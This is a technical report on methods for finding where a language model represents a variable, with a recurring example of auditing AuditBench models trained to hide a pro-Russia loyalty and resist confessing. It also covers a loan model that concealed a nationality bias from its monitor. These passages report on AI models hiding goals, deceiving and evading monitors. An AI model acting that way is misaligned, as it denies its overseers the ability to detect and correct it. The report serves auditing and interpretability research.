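# Supervised and Unsupervised Methods for Locating a Variable in a Language Model When the Variable Is Not Known in Advance

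## What has to be known before a variable can be located in a model?

A language model is a neural network that converts text into numbers, passes them through a stack of layers and predicts the next piece of text. Its developers choose the training procedure, but training produces the computation, so nobody can look up where the model represents something like "this sum carries a one" or "this user is an evaluator". Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover such quantities from the numbers inside the model. Supervised methods start from a quantity that the researcher has already named and illustrated with labelled examples. Unsupervised methods break the numbers into parts without a specified target, and the researcher names the parts afterwards. Supervised methods tend to locate their target more accurately, but an auditor searching for a hidden goal often can't name it in advance.

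### Activations, directions and subspaces

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each layer and token position, the model computes a vector of numbers called an activation. In a transformer, the architecture most language models use, the main activation at each position is a running total called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) expresses this total as the token's initial encoding plus everything added so far by attention, which moves information between positions, and by feed-forward blocks, which transform it in place. Later layers read from the residual stream, which makes it a common place to search.

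Each number in the vector is often called a neuron, and many neurons respond to several concepts that look unrelated to a human reader. A popular explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more concepts than the activation has dimensions, so the concepts have to share neurons. Barez and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, since neurons can respond to several concepts even in networks with enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

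Researchers therefore look for directions. A direction is a fixed vector φ with as many entries as the activation h, and the projection φᵀh measures how strongly h points that way. A subspace is a set of directions treated as one unit. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example. Its network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only when both are 1. The two hidden neurons hold the inputs after a rotation by 20 degrees, so (0, 1) becomes (−0.34, 0.94) and (1, 1) becomes (0.60, 1.28). The output is "true" when the two neurons add up to more than 1.8. The network makes no mistakes, yet neither neuron holds either input. Rotating the hidden vector back by 20 degrees recovers the two inputs as its first and second coordinates.

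The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that concepts correspond to directions. In its strong version, every concept has a direction, and an activation is approximately a weighted sum of these directions, h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …. In its weak version, at least some concepts have directions. Barez and colleagues find good support for the weak version and substantial evidence against the strong one, including concepts that models spread over several interacting subspaces. A method that searches only for single directions can miss such concepts.

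### Reading a property and changing the output

The simplest supervised tool is the probe, a small classifier that predicts from an activation whether some property is present. To train one, a researcher needs a property, inputs labelled for it, and the model's activations on those inputs.

A successful probe shows only that the labels can be predicted from the activations. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes a probe for grammatical category that may rely on the identity of the word, because particular words go with particular categories. Even a probe that reads the right property doesn't show that the model uses it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared models trained on a main dataset with models trained on a control dataset, where a linguistic property didn't help with the task. Probes recovered the property about equally well from both. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) tests for use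 more directly, by deleting a property from the activations and checking whether the model's predictions get worse. It found that high probing accuracy was a poor guide to whether the model uses a property.

Probe accuracy can be a poor guide to where a model uses a variable. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activations at the objects' positions flipped the model's answer, even though probes recovered little of the count from them. By the final layer, probes read the count accurately at those positions, but replacing the activations no longer affected the answer.

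Showing that a network uses a variable requires an intervention, and an intervention is informative only if the researcher can predict what should change. The prediction comes from a causal model, a small explicit algorithm with named variables that the researcher proposes as a description of what the network computes. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses addition as one example. Its causal model splits two numbers into ones and tens, sets a carry variable to 1 when the ones add up to ten or more, and adds the carry to the tens.

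The standard test is the interchange intervention. In the causal model, the carry for 17 + 25 is 1. Replacing it with the carry from 30 + 47, which is 0, changes the answer from 42 to 32. To test the language model in the same way, researchers run it on both sums and copy the part of the activation suspected of holding the carry from the second run into the first, leaving the rest unchanged. If the model then outputs 32, that is one piece of evidence for the suspected location. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps, over many pairs of inputs, after which the language model outputs what the causal model predicts. From here on, "localization" means finding a part of the activation that carries a variable and through which the variable affects the output.

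The two-neuron network shows how the test exposes a wrong location. If we copy the first neuron's value from the input (1, 1) into a run on the base input (0, 1), the neurons add up to 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54. This is below the threshold, so the network still outputs "false", but the causal model predicts "true" when its first argument is switched to true. Copying the first rotated coordinate instead makes the network output "true", as predicted. The hypothesis about the algorithm was correct in both cases, so the first test failed only because it used the wrong direction.

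Distributed alignment search (DAS), introduced by Geiger and colleagues, automates the choice of subspace. It trains a subspace until swapping its values between two inputs has the effects that a causal model predicts. DAS requires that causal model and pairs of inputs, each labeled with the output the causal model gives after the swap.

### Supervision of the units and supervision of the choice

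A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to reconstruct a model's activations from a few active items in a large learned dictionary. Each item, called a feature, is a direction with a strength on each input. Training an SAE requires the model's activations on a large body of text, but no labels.

Mueller and colleagues divide the work of locating a variable into two steps. The first supplies the units, meaning the directions that count as candidates, and the second chooses which units correspond to the variable. This is a finer division than classing probes and DAS as supervised and SAEs as unsupervised. An SAE supplies thousands of units without any knowledge of the carry, but it does not identify which of them, if any, hold the carry. In the benchmark, a trained mask makes that choice by switching features on or off to maximise interchange intervention accuracy. Computing that accuracy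 requires the causal model, so the selection is supervised even though the SAE's training is not.

| Procedure | Source of the units | Source of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Labels for the property | Same labels, same step |
| DAS | Causal model and input pairs | No separate choice: the subspace is built for the variable |
| SAE with a trained mask, as in Mueller and colleagues | Unlabelled activations | Causal model and input pairs |
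| SAE features ranked by how well they predict an outcome | Unlabelled activations | A measured outcome |
| SAE features listed for an auditor to read | Unlabelled activations | The auditor's judgement |

This split affects how to read comparisons between methods. When a benchmark compares an SAE with a mask against DAS, both methods are given the named variable, so the benchmark measures which method has better units, not how well either would do without a name. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva et al., 2025) draws a related distinction. The concept is an input to tasks such as detecting whether a text mentions dogs, and an output of tasks such as finding which concepts in a headline predict how many readers engage with it. The headline task belongs in the fourth row of the table because the researcher has a number to predict but doesn't know in advance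 which concept predicts it.

### Four situations

Methods that need a causal model follow what *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls a "what-then-where" strategy, in which researchers first propose the algorithm and then look for it in the activations. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, point out that proposing an algorithm requires understanding the task. People can write down a procedure for two-digit addition because they have mastered it, but nobody fully understands what a network that predicts how proteins fold does, so nobody can list the candidate algorithms for it.

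There are many cases between a complete proposal and no proposal. The literature has no agreed scale for them, so the four situations below, and their order, are this report's own.

Every situation uses the same example, taken from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark consists of 56 models that were deliberately trained to have known hidden behaviours, so that auditors can practise on them. Such models are called model organisms. One of the behaviours, "Secret Loyalty", is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. The training also taught the models to resist confessing when asked. What the auditor has in each situation is hypothetical unless it comes from the benchmark.

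In the first situation, the variable has a name and labels. Someone who knows about the training tells the auditor what the preference is. The auditor writes several hundred policy questions, labels those in which Russian interests are at stake, and trains a probe. To run DAS, the auditor also needs a causal model, perhaps one in which a variable "Russian interests at stake" influences the answer, and pairs of questions between which to swap activations. The labels can still mislead, because questions that touch Russian interests usually mention Russia, and a probe could score well by detecting only the mention.

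**Situation 2: a behaviour is known, but its cause is not.** The auditor has a set of answers in which the model argues against sanctions more strongly than the evidence warrants. The labels describe only the outputs. Loyalty to Russia would produce such answers, but so would a general dislike of sanctions or a habit of agreeing with whatever the user seems to think. The auditor can measure which parts of the activation change the slant and use those measurements as supervision for choosing among candidates. The auditor could also run DAS with "the answer is slanted" as the variable, but this would probably find where the slant is represented without showing what causes it.

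**Situation 3: only a contrast is known.** The auditor has no suspicious answers, but has the model from before the extra training (Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, in the benchmark) and the model from after it. Another contrast would be two collections of conversations, one of them from users who complained. "Before" and "after" can serve as rough labels, but they cover everything that differs between the two models. In *AuditBench*, the extra training also taught the model to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 and to deflect attempts to extract a confession, so a search for what changed can find those behaviors as well as the loyalty.

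**Situation 4: nothing is known beyond the model.** The auditor can talk to the model and read its activations, but has to invent every prompt. Sheshadri and colleagues put an AI agent in roughly this position, except that it knew a behaviour had been planted. The agent conversed with the model, with or without additional tools, until it had produced 25,000 tokens, and then submitted ten guesses at the behaviour. Unsupervised methods also depend on the choice of prompts. The benchmark's SAE tool gathered features from 50 generic prompts, and a preference that surfaces in policy discussions may not show up in features gathered from prompts about other topics.

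An auditor can move up this ordering by guessing the variable. For example, an agent that guesses that the model favours Russia can then write labelled questions and work as in situation 1. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that producing the right hypothesis from a large space of possibilities is hard, although checking one against the evidence is easy.

### Why hidden goals and unforeseen deception seldom reach situation 1

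Some safety-relevant variables are easy to name and label because they track something in the input that the auditor controls. One example is "this user is an evaluator", since the auditor decides who is asking and can vary it. Whether the model believes it is a separate question. A model's goal is harder to label because it is not in the input.

An auditor looking for a hidden goal usually has no name for it either. The fourteen behaviours in *AuditBench* include embedding coded messages about AI welfare in what the model takes to be synthetic training data, inventing citations on AI safety topics, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from one particular company. Probes prepared in advance would have had to include one for each behaviour. Asking the model to name the goal is unreliable when its training has rewarded it for not doing so. More often, the auditor has some odd behaviour,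 or an earlier version of the model to compare with, or neither (situations 2 to 4).

Deception has a name, but Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that it lacks trustworthy labels. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve a goal. Labelling an example as strategic deception therefore requires knowing what the model believes and what its goal is. They discuss a model trained to summarise loan applications, with a reward for favouring certain nationalities and a penalty for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor did not detect. The transcript would look the same whether the model planned to conceal its reasons or had merely learned to use harsher wording.

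Role-play raises a similar doubt, because a model that lies inside a fictional scenario may only be following instructions. A prompt can also change what the model treats as true, so that a statement that looks like a lie is not one. Smith and colleagues accept that a detector trained on simple, clear-cut lies might also work on strategic ones, but nobody can check this without confidently labelled strategic examples, which they think the field currently lacks. A probe trained on the clear-cut cases is therefore supervised for a related variable, and nobody knows how closely that variable is related to strategic lying.

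Finally, even with a good name and good labels, the auditor's concept may not match one the model uses. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information that need not have a natural human description, and Mueller and colleagues caution that the concepts a model uses for a task may be unrelated to those a person would use. The phrase "loyalty to Russia" might correspond to one direction in the model, to several whose values diverge on unusual questions, or to a quantity that correlates with loyalty only on the prompts the auditor wrote.

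## How does supervised search use the named variable, and what happens when the name is wrong?

Because DAS takes its training labels from the causal model, the search still runs if the causal model contains the wrong variable. It may end with a low score, which doesn't indicate what the right variable is, or, if the search has enough freedom, with a high score for a variable the network doesn't use.

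### Training a subspace for a named variable

In one task that Geiger and colleagues used to test DAS, a small network receives four objects. The correct answer is "true" if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, while (A, B, C, C) is false. The researcher first proposes a causal model of the task. Here the model computes two intermediate variables, "the first two match" and "the last two match", and outputs "true" when they have the same value.

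The researcher then builds pairs of inputs, each with a base input, whose run the swap will alter, and a source input, which supplies the new value. For example, the base might be (A, A, B, B) and the source (A, B, C, D). The correct answer to both is "true". In the causal model, replacing the base's value for "the first two match" with the source's value makes it false, while "the last two match" stays true. The output therefore becomes "false", which the researcher records as the label for the pair. This pair is a demanding test because a network can't produce that label by repeating its answer to either input.

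Next, the researcher picks a layer, a token position and a number of directions, k. DAS begins with k random directions φ₁, …, φₖ, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. It runs the network on both inputs, records the base activation h_b and the source activation h_s at the chosen place, and replaces h_b with

h′ = h_b + Σᵢ (φᵢᵀh_s − φᵢᵀh_b) φᵢ

The bracketed term is the difference between the source and base activations along one direction. Adding these differences to the base activation gives it the source's value along every trained direction and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The network then computes its output from h′.

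In two dimensions, let the base activation be (3, 1), the source activation (1, 5) and the single direction (0.6, 0.8). The base's projection is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6, and the source's is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.6. The difference is 2, so the base moves by 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) to (4.2, 2.6). Its projection is now 4.6, the same as the source's, and its projection onto the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6) is still −1.8. With the direction (1, 0), the base would instead move to (1, 1), and with (0, 1), it would move to (3, 5).

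DAS chooses among directions by comparing the network's outputs with the labels. Write y*(b, s) for the causal model's output after the swap. The loss is a cross-entropy, summed over the training pairs:

L = −Σ log p( y*(b, s) | b, with h_b replaced by h′ )

Here p is the probability the network assigns to the label after the replacement, so L is small when the swaps have the predicted effects. Gradient descent adjusts the directions to reduce L, while the network's weights and the causal model stay fixed. The researcher then measures interchange intervention accuracy, preferably on pairs held back from training.

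On the four-object task, DAS reached 100% accuracy in the first layer, though Geiger and colleagues measured this on the training pairs. The best alignment they found by trying groups of whole neurons reached 60%. When they tried a rival causal model whose only variable was the identity of the first object, accuracy stayed near 50%, which is chance, so DAS didn't find a good alignment for every model they proposed.

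The named variable affects which pairs are useful, because it has to differ between base and source in many of them. It also fixes the labels, since y* is the causal model's prediction for a swap of that variable. The labels shape the loss, which alone determines how the directions move. The swap formula does not refer to the variable.

### What Boundless DAS automates

The same pair of inputs can have opposite labels under two hypotheses. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) studied Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters trained to follow instructions, which was told to say yes only if an item's price was between two given amounts. One of the paper's causal models has the variable "the price is above the lower bound", and another has the whole price range as its variable. Suppose the base input has a price of $3.50 and a range of $2 to $6, and the source input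 has a price of $5 and a range of $4 to $9. The price is above the lower bound in both, so copying that variable from the source into the base leaves the answer at "Yes". Copying the range instead changes the answer to "No", because $3.50 is outside the source's range.

Wu and colleagues introduced Boundless DAS to remove a different decision, the choice of k. For an activation of 1,024 numbers, a full search with ordinary DAS would mean training once for every k from 1 to 1,024. Boundless DAS rotates the whole activation and learns where the variable's block of rotated coordinates begins and ends. If the boundaries are ℓ and u, coordinate j gets the weight

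mⱼ = σ((j − ℓ)/β) · σ((u − j)/β)

where σ is the sigmoid, a smooth step from 0 to 1. The weight is close to 1 between the boundaries and close to 0 outside them. In the swap, each coordinate takes the fraction mⱼ of its value from the source and the remainder from the base. Training gradually lowers β, which sharpens the boundaries, and for the final test the researchers round every weight to 0 or 1.

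All four causal models tested on the price task give the right answer for every input, so Alpaca's ordinary answers could not distinguish between them. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. The two causal models built on boundary checks reached an interchange intervention accuracy of at least 85%. The models based on the price range and on its midpoint peaked at about 72%, compared with roughly 60% for a random rotation.

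This is good evidence for the boundary checks over the alternatives tried. But the researchers wrote all four candidates by hand and chose which layers and tokens to search. If they had considered only the midpoint and the range, their best result would have been 72%, and nothing in that result would have suggested a boundary check.

### A variable that does not turn up

Mueller and colleagues used DAS to search two language models for the carry in two-digit addition, which seems like a safe guess because people learn to add by carrying. They used the causal model of addition described earlier. On Gemma-2, accuracy averaged 31% across layers and reached 35% in the best layer. On Llama-3.1, it averaged 54% and reached 65%.

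Half of the pairs Mueller and colleagues used were random. The other half kept the tens digits and changed the carry, as with 17 + 75 and 11 + 71. Two random sums agree on the carry about half the time, and in those cases the correct output after the swap is the original answer. A swap with no effect would therefore score about 25% overall. Mueller and colleagues consider the Gemma-2 result chance-level and see only faint signs of success in Llama-3.1. They attribute the gap between the models to Llama-3.1's tokenizer, which encodes a multi-digit number as a single token. DAS did far better on a simple multiple-choice task, scoring above 90% in its best layers.

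Even Llama-3.1's 65% probably overstates the evidence for a carry. When the pairs differed only in the carry, the variable seemed to appear in the middle layers at the last token, but with random pairs the search failed completely. Mueller and colleagues suspect that the search had found the tens digit of the answer. For the pair 17 + 75 = 92 and 11 + 71 = 82, removing the carry from the first sum gives 82, but so does copying the tens digit of the second answer. For 17 + 25 = 42 and 30 + 47 = 77, removing the carry gives 32, while copying the tens digit gives 72.

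Mueller and colleagues suggest two explanations for the poor scores. The models may have no carry variable and add in some other way, or they may represent the carry non-linearly, so a method that swaps directions can't isolate it.

Here is an invented example of such a code. Suppose two numbers in the activation, a and b, are each +1 or −1. The carry is 1 when they have the same sign, and the network also uses a for some other purpose. Let the base be (1, 1) and the source (−1, 1). A clean swap should turn the carry off and leave a unchanged, which means moving the base to (1, −1). No swap along a single direction can do this, because the source differs from the base only in a. A swap along a direction with no a component has no effect, and a swap along any other direction changes a. Swapping both numbers also changes a. If the search could describe the activation by a and the product ab,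 swapping ab alone would move the base to (1, −1).

The search may also have missed a perfectly linear carry. Wu and colleagues warn that when a search finds no alignment, the algorithm could easily be at fault, and they report the best of three training runs because gradient descent can get stuck. Mueller and colleagues searched two token positions, with sixteen directions, and did not tune the settings exhaustively. They would have missed a carry stored at another token.

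A low score can't distinguish between these explanations because it only measures how often the output matched the label. After a swap into 17 + 25, the outputs 42, 72 and 5 are equally wrong. Reading the wrong answers might reveal more, since many 72s would point to the tens digit. But the researcher still has to think of the tens digit, write a new causal model, compute new labels and train again. Methods that try to learn the causal model from data aim to remove this work, which DAS leaves to the researcher.

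### A high score for the wrong variable

A high score does not prove that the named variable is the right one. Geiger and colleagues found a case of this in BERT, an early language model that they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The two sentences differed in a single word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies "A man is talking to someone in a car". A causal model with the variable "the first word entails the second" scored 100%.

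They then trained a second rotation inside the subspace they had found, which split the subspace almost perfectly into one part for each word. Swapping only the part for the first word had the effects predicted for that word's identity in 97 to 98% of cases. So the subspace seems to have held two words, with no separate record of how they were related. The original test couldn't reveal this, because copying both words into another run also copies their relation. The same check on "the first two match" in the four-object network scored near 50%, so there the subspace did hold the relation itself.

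In that case the subspace at least contained the information that determines the variable. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a more troubling case, in which a swap has the predicted effect through a route the network doesn't normally use.

For example, suppose an activation has two numbers and later layers use only the second. The activation is (1, 0) on prompt A and (−1, 0) on prompt B. The first number distinguishes the prompts but can't affect the output, so Makelov and colleagues would call its direction disconnected. The second number could affect the output but is the same on both prompts, so its direction is dormant. Copying either number from A to B doesn't change the output.

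If we instead swap along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2, the projections of A and B are 1/√2 and −1/√2, so B moves by √2 × v = (1, 1) to (0, 1). The second number is now 1, a value it had on neither prompt, so the output can change. The prompts' difference along the disconnected direction causes the swap to move B, but any change in the output comes from B's movement along the dormant direction. If the output changes as the causal model predicts, the diagonal has a low loss and DAS can converge to it.

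Makelov and colleagues argue that this can easily happen in real models, especially inside feed-forward blocks, because the hidden layer affects the rest of the model only through one weight matrix, which maps many directions to zero. Using DAS, they found a direction in one of these blocks that seemed to encode the position of names in a sentence. Yet earlier work had found that the block contributed almost nothing to the task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". They found similar cases in factual recall. They also used DAS to find another direction for the same position information, and this one held up under further experiments on the model's mechanism. They consider the residual stream less prone to the problem.

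A direct check for this is to split the trained direction into the part that later weights cancel and the part they read, then swap along only the part they read. In the toy example, this swap has no effect because that part is the same on both prompts. If the network uses the direction in ordinary runs, the swap should still change the output.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, published in 2024 by Wu, Geiger and other developers of DAS, disputes the word "illusion". Makelov and colleagues themselves note that the same mathematics can be described differently. If the two diagonals are taken as the axes of the toy example, both differ between the prompts and both affect the output, but in ordinary runs their effects cancel. On this description, the swap acted on a direction that does carry the variable, and it stopped the effects from cancelling.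 Makelov and colleagues find this implausible as a general account, because it would require pairs of directions that cancel in this way in nearly every feed-forward block between two components that exchange a feature. On either description, a successful swap shows that a subspace can control the output, but more evidence is needed to show that it does so when nobody intervenes.

### How much freedom the search should have

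All of these cases involve swaps along straight directions. The non-linear reading of the carry result is a reason to allow non-linear swaps too, and the definition of causal abstraction permits them. A researcher could replace the rotation with any reversible function, swap part of its output, and convert the result back into an activation.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the function is unrestricted, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. These are that different inputs produce different activations and, roughly, that every output is reachable from some activation. Intuitively, the activation then identifies the input, so the function can compute the named variable itself and, when mapping back, select an activation that produces the required answer. The function then contains the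 algorithm, so a perfect match doesn't require the network to contain it.

Their experiments show the same thing in practice. With non-linear functions, they reached 100% accuracy on the Mary-and-John task in untrained language models with random weights. They also aligned the task to the smallest models in the Pythia family, which can't solve it. On Geiger and colleagues' four-object task, accuracy was above 80% in random networks. Geiger and colleagues had tested ordinary DAS on random networks themselves, and it did no better than chance on small ones. But accuracy rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the sixteen-number input, so even rotations can exploit random structure when there is enough of it.

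If the model encodes the carry non-linearly, DAS will miss it. A more flexible search might find it, but might also appear to find it in a model that can't add. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to trade the complexity of the function against its accuracy. They did observe that the function needed for a perfect score becomes simpler as a model trains. This suggests comparing the trained model with a random one under the same kind of function, and counting only the difference between their scores as evidence.

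Other controls work within ordinary DAS. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues trained a single direction to switch a verb between singular and plural, as in "The man near the cabinet is" and "The men near the cabinet are". They then kept the same kind of context but replaced the two possible continuations with unrelated words, "dog" and "run". A direction that specifically carries grammatical number shouldn't push the model from one to the other. They also tested directions trained in one language on other languages, where the effect was significantly larger than in the controls. This is a harder test than holding out some pairs from the same template, because a direction that relied only on particular English words would be expected to fail it.

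### A hypothesis that is right for some inputs

Many scores, such as the 72% for the midpoint in the price task, are not close to either chance or 100%. A score like this doesn't show whether the hypothesis is slightly wrong everywhere or right for some inputs and wrong for others. Li, Tan and colleagues (*Bucketing the Good Apples*, 2026) separate these possibilities by looking at which pairs of inputs pass the test.

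The researchers begin with the inputs the network answers correctly and a candidate subspace, which DAS can supply. For every pair of inputs in a sample, they swap the subspace's values in both directions and link the pair if both swaps give the outputs the hypothesis predicts. In the resulting graph, a group of inputs with nearly all possible links is a region where the hypothesis works. Finding the largest such group exactly is computationally hard, so the algorithm starts from the ten inputs with the most links and adds others while at least 98% of the possible links are present. It sets aside the largest group it finds, which the researchers call a bucket, and repeats the search on the remaining inputs. The researchers then train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to, using either properties that a person has labelled or features from an SAE.

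Their clearest demonstration uses GPT-2 small, trained to compute (o₁ and o₂) or o₃, where each o is true half the time. They deliberately started with a causal model containing only the final answer. At one position in the seventh layer, DAS scored about 78%. The inputs there fell into two groups, according to whether "o₁ and o₂" was true. When it is false, the final answer equals o₃, so a subspace that holds only o₃ can be mistaken for one that holds the final answer. When it is true, the answer is always "true", so swapping o₃ between two such inputs can't cause an error. The failures come from swaps between the groups. If the subspace held only o₃, the expected score would be 1/2 + 1/2 × 10/16, or about 81%, close to the measured 78%.

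The buckets suggested a missing variable, "o₁ and o₂". Li and colleagues added it to the causal model and ran DAS again. They found a place where the new variable scored almost perfectly and an earlier place where it scored moderately. Bucketing the inputs at the earlier place separated them by o₁. In two rounds they had recovered the whole formula from the final answer. They could also rule out a different formula, (o₁ or o₃) and (o₂ or o₃), which tests of ordinary behaviour could not have ruled out because its outputs are identical.

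The other two experiments use pretrained models and show less. In one, Gemma-2 reads ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then answers a question like "Who filled a cup?" The hypothesis is that the model finds the answer by the position of the relevant statement. Only 24% of input pairs had links. The main bucket consisted mostly of questions about the first three statements and the last one, so the hypothesis holds near the start and end of the list but fails in the middle. Earlier researchers had found this pattern by hand, so it is a useful check on the method. The hypothesis scored 98% on new inputs picked out by a classifier using SAE features, compared with 90% on those picked out by a classifier given only the statement's position.

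The other experiment used a variant of DAS to try to isolate the language of a city in Llama-3.1 without disturbing its country, continent or time zone. The resulting subspace scored 14.3% on held-out pairs. Bucketing produced an English group and a Spanish group, each scoring about 98%, and a remainder where almost every swap failed. Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace distinguishes a few large language groups but loses the finer differences. The 98% scores are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because two cities in the English bucket share a language. Swapping it should leave the answer unchanged, so a subspace with no influence on the output would also pass. This is less of a problem for the Gemma-2 result, because its main bucket mixes several positions and many of the swaps have to change the answer.

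Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a task and a candidate hypothesis before it can start, and that they tried it mostly on hypotheses with a single variable. It also needs many runs, since swapping in both directions between every pair of prompts takes about 260,000 interventions with 512 prompts, the number used in the Gemma-2 experiment.

Even so, it requires less than ordinary DAS, because the first hypothesis can be the output itself. The auditor who has slanted policy answers but no explanation for them could start with "the answer is slanted" and look for a layer where it scores moderately. If questions that touch Russian interests then fell into one bucket and the rest into another, the auditor could name and test that as a candidate cause. Someone would still have to notice what the questions in a bucket have in common. In the formula task, the researchers could describe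 the buckets with the truth values of o₁, o₂ and o₃ because they had written those variables into the task themselves.

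## What can be found when no variable is named?

DAS takes its labels from a named variable. A method without those labels still needs a quantity to optimise, and the researcher must be able to compute it from the activations. Any such quantity is lower for some decompositions than for others, so choosing one means assuming something about the form variables take.

Sparse autoencoders rely on the assumption that only a few features are active at once, neighbor distance minimization on the assumption that activations divide into nearly independent subspaces, and unsupervised causal abstraction discovery on the assumption that neurons affect one another through a small number of shared factors. If the variable an auditor needs doesn't have the assumed form, training can finish normally without finding it.

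### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE consists of an encoder, which converts an activation h into a list of feature strengths z, and a decoder, which converts the strengths into an approximate activation ĥ:

z = σ(W h + b)

ĥ = D z + b′

Training sets W, D, b and b′. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, and there are usually many more features than numbers in the activation. The function σ makes most of the strengths 0. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the usual loss, which apart from a technical extra term is

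L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ S(z)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises codes with too much activity, for example by adding up the strengths, and λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to accuracy. The top-k variant (TopK) needs no penalty, because its σ keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to 0. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) used k = 40 with 4,096 features for activations of 768 numbers.

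A sparsity penalty can help isolate a concept that no one has labeled. Suppose a dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (1.2, 1.6). The first two features can rebuild it together with strengths 1.2 and 1.6, or the third can rebuild it alone with strength 2. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the penalty grows with the sum of the strengths, which is 2.8 in the first case and 2 in the second, so the loss is lower when only the third feature is active. If the model represents a concept along (0.6, 0.8), the penalty has helped to isolate that concept.

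A trained SAE returns numbered features. To describe one, researchers collect passages on which it is active and read them, or have a language model summarise what they have in common. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, scored such descriptions by detection, in which a language model uses a feature's description to separate 100 passages on which the feature is active from 100 on which it isn't. Guessing would score about 0.5. The average was 0.72, and a quarter scored below 0.62. A description about percent signs that mark proportions scored 0.95, while "Punctuation marks", the description of another feature, scored 0.49.

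A good detection score means that the description predicts when the feature is active, but the score doesn't measure how the feature affects the output. The description "mentions of Russia" could score well whether or not the feature slants the model's policy answers.

### What the dictionary leaves out

An SAE never reconstructs activations perfectly, and a variable can be in the part it misses. In Nelson and colleagues' experiment on Pythia-160M, a small language model, the TopK SAE left a squared error of 0.166 on activations scaled to length 1, so the reconstruction missed about a sixth of their squared length.

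Leask and colleagues tested whether the missing part contains new information or only reflects imprecise copies of features already in the dictionary. They added features from a larger SAE's dictionary to a smaller one. If an added feature improves the reconstruction, the smaller dictionary lacked that information. If it makes the reconstruction worse, the smaller dictionary already had the information and the added feature duplicates it. On GPT-2 small, they went from 768 features to 12,288 in four steps. At every step, the larger dictionary had features that improved the smaller one's reconstruction on average, so the smaller dictionaries lacked some information entirely.

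Rare concepts are especially easy to miss. At equal strength, a direction active on one token in 100,000 contributes a thousandth as much to the average loss as one active on one token in 100. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested recovery on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions. Three of the four SAE designs reconstructed the activations well but found almost none of the directions, and one found only 3 directions. The fourth, TopK, found 99.9%. In a harder test, where some directions were active much more often than others, TopK found 43% and the other designs found 7 to 9%. Nearly all the directions found in that test were among the most frequently active.

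An SAE trained on general text might therefore have no feature for a preference as narrow as the "Secret Loyalty" one in *AuditBench*.

### Features that split, combine and absorb one another

A larger dictionary recovers more information but also divides it up differently. Leask and colleagues cite a feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, that in a larger SAE splits into separate features for letters, digits and encoded plain text. An auditor could reasonably treat any of these as the variable.

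Larger dictionaries also merge concepts. Suppose a model represents "blue" and "square" along perpendicular directions, each with strength 1. Two separate features have a total strength of 2, but a single "blue square" feature halfway between them needs only 1.41. With three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary might contain six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, while a larger one could contain nine, one for each combination. The larger dictionary has the lower penalty on total strength, even though the model stores colour and shape separately.

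Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first to find features that combine several others. The second SAE broke an "Einstein" feature into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among other parts. They conclude that no dictionary size gives the one correct list of features, and recommend trying several sizes for the task at hand.

Absorption also occurs because it reduces the number of active features. Suppose one feature responds to words starting with L and another to the word "lion". If the "lion" direction includes the component for the initial letter, the general feature can stay off for that word. A description of the general feature as "words starting with L" would then be wrong about "lion". Similarly, a feature for Russian interests could stay off for gas pipelines if a pipeline feature had absorbed the connection. Paulo and Belrose, who describe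 the "lion" case from earlier work, found no absorption in their own SAEs. But they trained these on feed-forward blocks, and researchers had mostly tested for absorption on the residual stream.

### Different dictionaries from the same data

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on the same feed-forward block of Pythia-160M, with the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They then paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. They counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between its encoder vectors and between its decoder vectors, where 1 means the same direction.

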